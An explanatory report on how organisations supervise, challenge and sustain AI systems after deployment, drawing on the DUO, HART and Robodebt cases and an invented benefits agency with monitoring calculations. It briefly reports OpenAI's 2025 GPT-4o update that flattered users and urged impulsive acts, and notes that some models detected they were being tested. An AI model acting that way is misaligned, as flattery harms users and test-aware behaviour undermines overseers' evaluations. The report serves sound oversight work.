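# Institutional capacity to supervise, challenge and sustain AI systems after deployment

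## What institutions have to do once an AI system is in use

Institutional capacity is the staff, skills, authority, information, money and routines that let an organisation perform a task repeatedly. Once a hospital, bank, public agency or firm starts to rely on an AI system for real work, somebody has to monitor what the system does and its effects, and somebody has to be able to dispute what it does and get it changed. The organisation also has to keep the system funded, maintained and understood until it stops using the system.

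The usual methods for judging AI examine the model, its training data and the developer's process, and leave out most of what an institution has to do once the system is in use. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) reviews the common methods and finds that none can establish, on its own, whether the receiving organisation has qualified reviewers or can get the data it needs. Its evidence comes from two projects in a large national school system. One tool estimates young children's body measurements from photographs, and the other looks for early signs of learning difficulty in recordings of children reading aloud. Both looked technically promising, but neither had got past a limited pilot when the paper was written. They were held up by approvals, data access and the need for qualified people to whom a school could refer a flagged child. The paper acknowledges that two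 cases do not prove a theory. In these projects, the gaps were visible because the work stalled. When a system goes live and works, the same gaps in the organisation are harder to spot.

### Deployment and the limits of testing

*Deployment* means the period that starts when an AI system enters at least partial working use. It includes a pilot in a dozen schools as well as a system's fifth year of use.

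Tests before deployment show how a system performed on chosen cases under arranged conditions. Both can change once the system is in use, as when a benefits office redesigns its application form or a recession brings in claimants of a kind the system rarely encountered in training. The team behind the school photograph tool similarly decided against a faster rollout because the training data still covered too narrow a range of the children it would encounter. Many systems also give different outputs for the same input, and Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that some models have detected that they were being tested.

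Once an AI system is in use, people use it for purposes that testers did not anticipate, and suppliers change it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Within days, users had a different system without having changed any settings. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The results of OpenAI's tests before release had generally been good, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy. The company also acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not treated as a priority.

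### Who is involved

The *developer* builds a model or system and supplies it. The *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work. The EU AI Act says "provider" where this text says developer, and defines the term slightly more broadly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, a body that has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. A public agency can therefore be both provider and deployer. The developer's role continues after delivery. Providers collect and review experience from use so that they can correct faults quickly, which the Act calls "post-market monitoring".

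The *reviewer* is whoever inside the deployer looks at an output before the organisation acts on it, such as a caseworker, radiologist or loan officer. The *affected person* is the claimant, patient or borrower whom the output concerns, who can often see at once that a fact about them is wrong but seldom knows how the system used it. An *outside supervisor* is a regulator, auditor, tribunal or court with the power to examine the deployer's use of the system.

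### Supervising, challenging and sustaining

To *supervise* a system is to observe it and its effects, and to correct individual or recurring errors. An organisation can run a system for years without doing this, as DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, did from 2012 to 2023. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO gave each of them a risk score to help decide whom to investigate for abusing it, sometimes with an unannounced home visit. The score was based on the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes it as a simple rule-based algorithm, so it would have been easy to check.

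Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) reports that DUO never evaluated its risk-scoring system. While the system was in use, DUO's own employees and students' lawyers raised concerns about bias, which the agency did not investigate properly. The education minister halted the system in June 2023, after allegations in the press. Research then commissioned by the minister found that students with a non-European migration background were disproportionately likely to be placed in the high-risk groups, and the government apologised. Amnesty campaigns against such systems, so its account alone might not be conclusive. However, PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), which quotes Aleid Wolfsen of the Dutch data protection authority, also reports that DUO had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked.

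To *challenge* is to question whether a system, or a decision about it, is right, with the power to get it changed. That power is the most important part of the definition, and US bank supervisors call a demanding version of this "effective challenge". OpenAI's sycophantic update is a case of fairly good supervision but weak challenge. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But the offline tests looked good, and OpenAI launched the update after users also liked it in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users.

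OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. Its monitoring had detected a problem by Sunday, and on Monday the company began to restore the old version. Testers had raised doubts before the launch but had no power to stop it. Those who overruled them had a difficult judgement to make, because nobody had named sycophancy as the problem and the testers' vague unease was hard to weigh against good quantitative results. Still, OpenAI called the decision wrong and committed to letting such judgements block future releases.

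To *sustain* a system is to keep it maintained, funded, understood and replaceable until it retires. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a machine-learning tool called HART in 2016 to sort people in custody into high, medium and low risk of reoffending. The force did much of what a careful deployer should. It worked with universities on a legal and ethical framework, and took part in a study that followed people for two years and compared the tool's forecasts with those of custody officers. According to Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, the force stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refreshing the model under proper oversight. Fair Trials, a group that wants such tools banned, dates the end to 2021 and counts 12,200 people assessed in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled*.

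Stopping a tool that an institution cannot maintain is far better than what happened at DUO over eleven years. But the institution seems to have learned how much upkeep the tool needed only after it had helped to decide which of those thousands of people could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution.

### A rule is not a capacity

Most organisations that use AI for serious decisions have a policy, which often includes a requirement such as "a human reviews each case". An untrained temporary worker who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day would meet that requirement. The policy should instead describe a qualified reviewer who has enough time and information to judge each case, and the authority to overrule the system without asking permission. Legara and colleagues observe that guidance typically calls for human review but offers no way to confirm that the reviewers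 and their authority exist, and that review becomes "nominal" where they do not.

The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. That duty is not yet in force. According to AI Act Documents' *Article 26*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Early signs of how firms will meet it are not encouraging. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, says that teams asked for evidence of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. That is a practitioner's impression, not a survey finding.

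Australia's Robodebt scheme showed how little a formal duty guarantees. The scheme, which used ordinary automation rather than AI, took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and sent out a debt notice when the result did not match what the person had declared. This method produces errors for anyone whose earnings rise and fall. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

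People could appeal to a tribunal, and the welfare department had a branch to deal with appeals. At the public inquiry that followed, counsel suggested to the branch's manager that she had a duty to consider the tribunal's decisions. She answered that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of them each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, so headcount alone can hardly explain the problem. The branch seems to have lacked a routine for picking out the rulings that cast doubt on the whole scheme and putting them before someone who could stop it.

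In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, gave reasons for concluding that the debts had no legal basis. The department did not appeal against his decisions. The inquiry found that it "felt free to reject the reasoning" and went on averaging incomes, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. A person's appeal could therefore correct their own debt without stopping the department from using the same method on others. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, a minister in a later government, cited the inquiry for a figure of 424 tribunal decisions against the method. He was attacking his opponents in parliament at the time, which is a reason to treat the transcript with caution. But the Australian Government's formal response also repeated the inquiry's finding that institutional checks should have ended the scheme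 long before a federal court found it unlawful.

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase* that an organisation cannot buy oversight of AI along with the software. It has to build its own programme, with staff, training and a maintenance budget. He compares this to fire safety, where a smoke detector is useful only in a building that also has an evacuation plan and a way to put out fires. His essay relies on analogies with aviation and engineering and contains no data on AI, but Robodebt fits it well, because the tribunal gave warnings for years without an adequate response.

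### An invented benefits agency

Real agencies rarely publish enough figures for the calculations later in this report, so they use an invented benefits agency. It handles 200,000 claims a year, of which 4,000 contain a serious error. An AI system reads every claim and flags 10,000 for a caseworker to check. Of those flags, 3,200 are correct, and the system misses the other 800 claims with serious errors.

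| Invented agency, one year | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,200 | 6,800 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 189,200 | 190,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 196,000 | 200,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 3,200 out of 10,000, or 32%. *Sensitivity* is the share of real errors that the system catches, here 3,200 out of 4,000, or 80%. Precision matters to the caseworker who opens the flagged files and to the 6,800 people whose correct claims were flagged, while sensitivity matters to whoever has to answer for the errors the system missed.

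A precision of 32% is rather good when only 2% of all claims contain a serious error. If the agency's caseworkers checked 10,000 claims at random, they would find about 200 serious errors, whereas the 10,000 claims the system flags contain 3,200. Overall accuracy, which people tend to ask for first, is close to useless here. The invented system is right about 192,400 of 200,000 claims, or 96.2%, but a system that never flagged anything would score 98% even though it would find no errors.

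Durham's tool, HART, shows how far apart such figures can be even when both are accurate. Of the people who came back into custody for a serious offence, HART had rated 89.8% as high risk (its sensitivity), against 81.2% for the custody officers. Across all forecasts, HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. Fair Trials says that the tool was deliberately designed to overestimate risk, which would help to explain the gap, since a forecaster who rates more people as high risk will miss fewer of those who are.

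We know how many errors occur at the invented agency only because the example specifies the number. In a real office, the 800 missed claims would be among 190,000 that nobody had a reason to open.

The invented agency's system is successful by ordinary technical standards. But the table doesn't show whether a caseworker may overrule a flag, whether anybody reads the appeals, or who will pay for the system next year. How can a system succeed technically while the institution around it governs it badly? And if the agency reports 32% and 80% this year and in each of the next four, how could such steady results hide growing fragility, meaning a loss of the ability to notice a failure, absorb it or recover from it?

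## Why a working system can lack an owner, and how to assign one

Suppose the invented benefits agency built its claims-checking system as a project. It gave the team eighteen months, a budget and a target of launching a system that catches at least 75% of serious errors. The team launched on time, and the system caught 80% of them. The project had met every measure the agency set, so the agency closed it and the team moved on to other work.

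After that, the system had users, a supplier and a help desk, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether the agency should keep using it. The committee that approved the launch reviews only proposals, so it did not review the system once it was running. The IT department kept the software available. The head of claims received 10,000 flags a year and assumed that IT would speak up if something was wrong with them.

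A year later, the head of payments tells staff to hold back money on flagged claims until a caseworker has checked them, although the committee had approved the flags only for choosing which claims to check. The 6,800 people a year whose correct claims are flagged now wait for money the agency owes them. The system's precision and sensitivity cannot show this change, because they measure whether the flags are right, not what the agency does with them.

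Reopening the decision to use a system gets harder with time. *When the AI Is Ready, But the Institution Is Not* (2026), an essay that accompanies the readiness paper by Legara, Jose and Martinez, argues that even a small pilot can lead an organisation to treat continuing as the default, because it has spent money, put a team together and attached its leaders' names to the project. The essay offers no data for this observation from practice, but it would explain why an organisation that examines a system closely before launch might never do so again.

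### Assessing the institution before launch

Legara and colleagues propose a framework called Institutional Alignment Readiness, which a team applies to one system at one scale of use. An organisation can be good at AI in general and still be unready for a particular tool. The framework has five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the institution needs |
|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | A route to approval, someone with the authority to say go, pilot or no-go, and a fit with front-line work and the service calendar |
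| Data ecosystem maturity | Access to representative data, and people who can label and refresh it |
| Human oversight capacity | Qualified reviewers who can overrule the system, and somewhere to send the people it flags |
| Fiscal sustainability | Money for operation, maintenance and retraining after the pilot |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | A legal basis for using the data, consent where the law requires it, and a way for people to contest results |

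Under the framework, some gaps block deployment, some limit it to a pilot, and others only need monitoring. The framework does not combine them into a total score. For example, the project stops if nobody has established that the institution may lawfully share the data, but a small pilot with tighter safeguards might still be reasonable if too few operators have been trained. The team then places the system in one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. The paper recommends that technical staff, compliance experts, front-line operators and an external reviewer make this assessment together before the pilot and repeat it at every later stage.

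The two school projects illustrate such gaps. The team behind the photograph tool visited a school, collected data and developed an early model within two months. Extending the data collection to more schools took over six months longer, because the team had to negotiate approval and access across many sites. The school calendar also limited when data collection and use of the tool could begin or take place. By the time of the paper, the tool had reached about a dozen schools.

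The speech tool started as a different project, which the team gave up because the data it needed did not exist in usable form. The people who had asked for the new version then needed a lot of coordination before they had something the school system could govern. Before the project could go further, internal reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, rules against stigmatising labels, and a plan for keeping the project going when leaders changed.

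Some of these conditions depended on others. The rules on ethics and consent determined which staff could lawfully see a risk score, and therefore who could refer a child for help. A school system that appointed reviewers before settling these rules might choose people who were not allowed to see the scores.

The evidence for the framework is thin. All three authors work at an AI research centre in the Philippine Department of Education, and they derived the five dimensions from the same two cases they use to illustrate them, so a good fit is to be expected. Nobody has yet tested whether systems that do well on the framework perform better in use, and the paper calls for independent teams to try the framework in other sectors and countries.

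Both projects stalled before broad rollout, so they cannot show what harm follows when an institution launches a system without being ready. In a way, governance worked in both cases, since reviewers saw gaps and held the tools back. The invented agency, by contrast, could have passed on all five dimensions on launch day and still had no owner for its system a year later.

### How common the gap is

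In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA found that some firms had started using AI tools before they had clear arrangements for governing them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise a problem or dispute a decision, and firms that added governance later still had gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator thinks many firms still invest too little in governance, and that some did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

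The evidence on frequency is no more precise than "some" and "many". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the FCA offers 20 brief case studies and describes its examples as illustrative. They show that the gap exists in regulated firms but not how often it occurs.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. In *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin reports that 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had a central forum for governing AI or model risk. Firms widely reported human approval, reviews before deployment and checks on vendors. Continuing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common, although Lewis Silkin gives no figure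 for the difference.

That contrast fits the story of the invented agency well, but it might be narrower than it looks. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes the same finding as one about controls on data risk, which would cover leaks of confidential data better than wrong decisions. It also notes that 196 firms responded, but most of the detailed results come from the 105 that completed the full survey and describe those firms, not the sector. The firms were also reporting on themselves, which probably makes them look better than they are.

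The survey also gives some evidence against the idea that systems lack owners, since most firms reported formal accountability, typically with business leaders or executives responsible for AI systems and their outputs. So the problem in UK finance may be less a missing owner than an owner who does little, or can do little, after launch. For systems built in-house, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. Supplier systems made up 53% of the systems that firms considered most important. Supervisors have also been asking banks and insurers about their models for years. A benefits agency or a hospital might well have less in place, but a survey of financial firms can't show whether it does.

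### Finding out what is in use

An organisation cannot assign an owner to a system it doesn't know it has, so it first needs an inventory. The FCA's paper covers tools that a firm develops itself, buys from a supplier, gets as part of another product, or lets staff use to support decisions. The last two kinds are the easiest to miss because nobody buys them as AI. For example, a document program gains a summarising feature in a routine update, or a caseworker pastes a claimant's letter into a public chatbot. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to also consider service providers that may depend on AI.

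No single method will find all the AI an agency relies on. Purchase records and expense claims show what people have paid for, and network logs show visits to AI services. The agency can ask each supplier whether its product or staff use AI. It should then ask its own employees, and promise that nobody who answers honestly by a certain date will get into trouble. Without that promise, the people with the most to report have the strongest reason to keep quiet. At the invented agency, the IT department's list had nine AI tools, and the search found 41.

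Each tool gets an entry. The one for the claims-checking system might look like this.

| Field | Entry at the invented agency |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Choosing which claims a caseworker checks |
| Uses not approved | Holding back payment, starting a fraud investigation, rating staff |
| Supplier and version | Supplier's name, model version, date of the last change |
| Data | Application form and payment history |
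| Scale | 200,000 claims and 10,000 flags a year |
| Consequence | High |
| Accountable owner | Head of claims |
| Who checks the output | Caseworkers |
| Fallback | Caseworkers choose claims by simple written rules |
| Funding ends | Close of the next financial year |
| Next review | A date, with the name of whoever will run the review |

The row listing unapproved uses is worth including. A caseworker could have pointed to it when the head of payments proposed holding back money. It also means that staff who want to use the system in one of those ways have to request it, and somebody has to grant or refuse the request, rather than practice changing quietly.

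An inventory goes out of date quickly unless certain events trigger an update. These should include a new model version, a new use, a new group of claimants, a redesigned form, a change in benefits law, a serious complaint and the owner's departure. The agency can observe most of these itself, but it may learn of a new model version only if the supplier mentions it, and OpenAI did not mention its sycophantic update. The contract therefore needs to require the supplier to give notice of changes. Lewis Silkin lists model updates among the terms that now get more attention when firms negotiate with AI suppliers. A yearly check should catch some of the changes that the triggers miss.

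### Ranking by consequence

Some of the 41 tools deserve more attention than others. The agency can rank each one by what happens if an output is wrong and nobody catches it, including how much the person loses, how many people are in the same position, and whether the agency can put it right afterwards. A tool that takes notes at internal meetings ranks low. The agency should rank each use separately, since the same summarising feature could rank low for press cuttings and high for the medical evidence in a disability claim.

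Mondaq suggests that a firm may be able to treat its use of AI as fairly low-risk if the system has little autonomy and people are heavily involved. That seems right for a tool that drafts routine letters, but it is risky as a general rule because a firm can claim that almost any system involves a person somewhere. Even DUO's risk scoring involved people, who investigated the students the score helped to select.

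It would be safer to rank each tool as though the reviewer caught nothing, and to lower the rank only when the agency has evidence that its reviewers catch errors. This puts more tools in the high group, at least at first. At the invented agency, 6 tools rank high, 11 medium and 24 low.

### One owner, with written powers

Every system needs one person, not a committee, who is accountable for it. On Mondaq's reading, the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for their use. These can be two people. At the invented agency, an analyst in the claims department oversees the system each day, and the head of claims is accountable for it.

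The head of claims is a better owner than the head of IT, who could only keep the software running. The head of claims can change what caseworkers do with a flag, move staff to check more flags, and go back to the old way of working. Complaints from claimants also reach that department first. But the system helps the head of claims meet targets with fewer staff, which is a reason to see its faults as minor. Someone outside the department therefore also needs the power to restrict or stop the system.

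The agency writes these powers down before it needs them.

| Decision | Who may take it at the invented agency |
|---|---|
| Approve a new use | The deputy director, after the owner and the legal team have given their views |
| Change the version, the data or the threshold for a flag | The owner, after a test on past claims |
| Restrict the system to some claims or offices | The owner or the chief risk officer |
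| Stop the system | The owner, the chief risk officer or the manager on duty |
| Restart it after a stop | The deputy director |

The scheme is designed so that more people can stop the system than can restart it or extend its use. A wrong stop slows the agency's work for some days, while a wrong extension can go on harming claimants for years. The same design would be a mistake where the old way of working is itself dangerous, such as in a hospital that has come to rely on a tool to spot urgent scans.

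Naming an owner in a table does little to guarantee that the owner will act. The department behind Robodebt had a branch for appeals but did not act on the tribunal's warnings. The owner needs to receive the information that would justify using these powers and have working hours set aside to read it. A head of claims who is assigned all six high-ranking systems on top of a full-time job does not have time to supervise them.

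### Handing over from the project

The best time to secure all this is before the project team leaves, because the team still has money and knows how the system works. The agency should keep the project open until the owner accepts the system in writing, and the owner should be free to refuse. Otherwise the signature will be a formality on the team's last afternoon. Reasonable conditions for acceptance would be these:

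- The owner's staff have produced the monthly figures themselves, without the project team's help. In an average month, that means following up about 830 flags and finding that about 270 were correct.
- The owner has a list of known faults, including the kinds of claimant on whom the team did little testing.
- The caseworkers have had their training and may overrule a flag without asking permission.
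- The supplier has named a contact, and the contract obliges it to give notice of changes and to answer auditors' questions.
- Next year's budget has a line for running and maintaining the system.
- The diary has a date for the first review, at which the owner has to make the case for continuing.

The last condition counters a pilot's momentum, because someone then has to argue for continuing it. For the first condition, the project team could spend a month watching without helping. Each time the owner's staff have to call the team, the agency learns of something the team never wrote down.

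There is less research on the supplier's side of a handover. Legara and colleagues suggest also assessing whether the developer or delivery team can maintain a system, support audits, respond to incidents and pass on what it knows, but they leave this for future work.

Many of the agency's 41 tools will have no project team left to hand them over. Governance for a system that is already running can only be added after deployment, although Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, has called that the wrong way round, according to Legal 500. The agency can appoint an owner now and give them three months to meet the same conditions. If the owner cannot meet them, the agency restricts the system to the uses it can oversee.

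### Whether a central register slows useful work

Staff with a good idea have some reason to worry that a central register will delay it. Getting approval and access for the school photograph tool took far longer than the early modelling. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, reports that cautious risk departments may be delaying AI projects. Participants disagreed about whether so much caution was necessary. They attributed the caution partly to a shortage of people with AI skills and partly to firms' wish to show regulators that they comply.

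Those complaints are about expert review, which makes a tool wait for a scarce specialist, whereas registering a tool means filling in a form. The delay becomes serious when an organisation combines the two and makes every tool wait for the specialist.

Suppose the invented agency spends 20 minutes on a form for each low-ranking tool, four hours on each medium one and 80 hours on a full review of each high one. The 24 low-ranking tools take 8 hours in total, the eleven medium ones 44 hours and the six high ones 480 hours. That makes 532 hours, 90% of which is spent on the six systems that could seriously harm claimants. Giving all 41 tools the full review would take 3,280 hours, about six times as much. The hours are guesses, but the ratio would stay roughly the same even if they were well off.

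The agency can let staff start using a low-ranking tool as soon as they have registered it. For a medium-ranking one, it can promise an answer within five working days and let the work go ahead if it misses that deadline. Only high-ranking systems have to wait for an answer. Experiments on made-up claims don't need to be registered.

This arrangement gives people a reason to describe their tools as less important than they are. Every few months, the agency could pick a few low-ranking entries and go to see how staff use them. It would also have to keep the form short, because once the form takes an afternoon, staff will stop filling it in and the agency will find more unregistered tools in its next search.

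## Monitoring performance when correct answers arrive late

The claims department at the hypothetical agency can track its system's precision, which is holding steady at 32%, with almost no extra work because caseworkers already open every flagged claim. It has no comparable figure for the errors the system misses, because nobody opens the claims that contain them.

Suppose a change in benefits law introduces a new kind of serious error into 1,000 claims a year that would otherwise have been correct. The system has never encountered this kind of error and misses every one.

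| Invented agency, one year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct flags | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Precision | 32% | 32% |
| Serious errors | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Serious errors missed | 800 | 1,800 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 64% |

The department can see only the top three rows, and none of them has changed. To fill in the others, it needs *ground truth*, the correct answer for checking an output. For a benefits claim, the department gets this only when a caseworker checks the whole claim or when an audit or complaint later reveals an error, and some errors are never found.

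### What practitioners find hard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems in use. One drew 33 people from federal agencies, another 26 outside experts, and the third 157 people from industry and universities. NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) sorts material from the workshops and a review of 87 papers into six kinds of monitoring. The last column gives examples for the invented agency.

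| Kind of monitoring | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of serious errors it catches |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Hours when caseworkers receive no flags |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Share of flags that caseworkers reject |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Claims worded to avoid a flag |
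| Compliance | Laws, standards and policies | Flags used to hold back payment |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Eligible people who stop claiming |

Workshop participants' most basic complaint was that they knew of no accepted standard for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. They also lacked visibility, because a developer may not know how customers use its model, the customer can't inspect the model, and neither can track an employee who uses a chatbot on a personal account. Suppliers release features before customers have worked out how to monitor them, and human checkers can't keep up as use grows.

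Incentives are weak too, since customers may not want to pay for monitoring and companies gain little by reporting their own incidents. Monitoring also takes money and people who understand AI, whom participants found hard to hire. One participant said that an organisation without them could have blind spots and be overconfident.

These are the views of people with an interest in the subject, and NIST did not measure how common each problem is. Still, practitioners seem to worry more than researchers do about how people work with these systems day to day. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security a smaller share.

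### Choosing measures and setting a baseline

*Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, divides measures into three levels. Technical measures, such as sensitivity, show whether the outputs are right. Operational measures, such as how often staff override the system, show what staff do with those outputs. Outcome measures, such as deaths from sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), show whether the tool improves what the institution bought it for. The guide describes monitoring only the technical level as the most common failure, but gives no figures for this.

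The invented agency could track sensitivity, the share of flags caseworkers reject, and the amount of money it wrongly pays or withholds. It would need to interpret the rejection rate carefully, because a high rate could mean that the flags are bad or that the on-screen explanations are poor, and a low rate could mean that caseworkers have stopped checking the flags.

The guide suggests reviewing overrides weekly or monthly, accuracy for different groups monthly, and outcomes quarterly or yearly. The NIST workshops reached no agreement on how often to monitor. It seems sensible to check most often where harm builds up fastest, and to check again whenever the system or the law changes.

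A baseline is the level of performance against which an organisation judges later results, and it has to come from the organisation's own cases. Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, reported an AUC of about 0.76 to 0.83 for its Epic Sepsis Model. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test on their own patients that found an AUC of 0.63. *Evaluation and Monitoring* reports that this was no better than a much simpler score doctors already used, and that hundreds of health systems had installed the model before the test was published. A hospital that used Epic's figure as its baseline might have spent years checking for a decline from a level the model had never reached there.

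That result describes the model as it was in 2021 and is weak evidence of what sepsis prediction can do now. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) cites later research on a different system, TREWS, which reduced organ failure and deaths in hospital. Standards have also changed since then. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, sets out what researchers should document when they validate a prediction model. The US Food and Drug Administration has drafted guidance in which it expects continuing monitoring of AI medical devices, but had not finalised it by early 2025.

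A hospital can get its own baseline from a silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases but staff do not see its predictions. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains that the trial's length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If the model predicts death within six months, the hospital must wait six months after the last prediction to score the whole trial.

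### Sampling the claims nobody opens

The invented agency can get ground truth on missed errors by having caseworkers fully check a random sample of unflagged claims. Before the change in the law, 800 of the 190,000 unflagged claims contained a serious error, or 0.42%. Afterwards it is 1,800, or 0.95%. The agency will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has risen to 0.95%. With the old rate as *p₀* and the new one as *p₁*, the standard formula for the sample size is:

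$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The fraction is 0.188/0.00526, or about 35.7. Its square is about 1,277, so the agency needs roughly 1,300 claims.

The formula is approximate because the number of errors in a sample must be a whole number. In 1,300 claims, the agency would expect five or six errors before the change and about twelve after it. If it raises the alarm at ten or more errors, the chance of a false alarm is about 5% and the chance of detecting the change is about 78%. Meeting both targets strictly would take about 1,440 claims.

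Checking 1,300 more claims adds 13% to the 10,000 flagged claims that caseworkers already check each year. Spread over a year, the extra checks come to about five per working day, but the agency then waits a year for a result. To get a result every three months, it would have to check 5,200 extra claims a year, more than half the number of flagged claims it checks.

Even then, the sample gives only a rough estimate of the system's sensitivity. If caseworkers find twelve errors, the agency's best estimate is about 65%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 78%. This result is enough to justify looking further, but the interval is far too wide to compare one year with the next.

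The sample also has to be random, because caseworkers who choose claims that look odd will tend to find the kinds of error they already know about. Once the agency knows the law has changed, it can take an additional sample from the claimants affected, among whom the new errors should be much more common. It should still keep the random sample, to detect errors caused by changes nobody has thought of.

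### Checking for changed inputs

*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the correct answers, that can make its outputs worse. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that such changes altered the pattern of sepsis alerts in hospitals during the first wave of COVID-19, and that one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off. A broken data feed can have a similar effect even when the patients have not changed.

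An organisation can check for changed inputs without waiting for correct answers. One common method, the population stability index (PSI), compares the share of cases in each group now, *aᵢ*, with the share at the baseline, *bᵢ*:

$$PSI = \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\ln\left(\frac{a_i}{b_i}\right)$$

Here is the calculation for claimants' main source of income at the invented agency.

| Main source of income | Baseline | Now | Contribution to PSI |
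|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 60% | 50% | 0.0182 |
| Self-employment | 10% | 20% | 0.0693 |
| No earnings | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0875 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 is a large shift. Under this rule, the agency would do nothing here, even though the share of self-employed claimants has doubled. That would be a mistake if the system judges self-employed people's income poorly, because the thresholds depend only on how far the mix of claimants has moved, not on how much harm the change could do.

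The index would not detect the 1,000 new errors either. Even if all of them came from people who had moved from employment to self-employment, the self-employed share would rise only from 10% to 10.5%, giving a PSI of about 0.0003. More likely, the claims would look the same as before, and only the correct answers would have changed. The index can also rise when nothing is wrong, for instance when seasonal workers apply every January.

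Still, the PSI is easy enough to compute every day for every field in the application form. If a software update leaves the income field blank on a third of claims, the agency would learn of it the next morning. But it shouldn't treat a low PSI as evidence that the system's outputs are still correct.

### Setting the alarm and deciding who responds

For a change in the error rate itself, the agency can use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It adds up small excesses over time, so that several slightly bad months can trigger an alarm even if none of them would do so alone. Each month the agency updates a running total, *S*:

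$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here *xₜ* is the number of errors in that month's sample and *k* is an allowance, set between the normal number and the number the agency wants to detect. If the total would fall below zero, it stays at zero. The agency raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit.

Suppose caseworkers check 150 random unflagged claims a month. They would expect to find 0.63 errors in a normal month and 1.42 after the change in the law, so an allowance of 1 is about right. If the next five samples contain 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2 errors, the running total, after subtracting the allowance each month, is 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. With a limit of 3, the alarm comes in the fifth month.

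The choice of limit trades false alarms against delay. These averages assume that errors occur at random and that the total starts at zero.

| Limit | Average time to a false alarm if nothing has changed | Average time to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 4 months |
| 3 | 6 years | 6 months |
| 4 | 15 years | 9 months |

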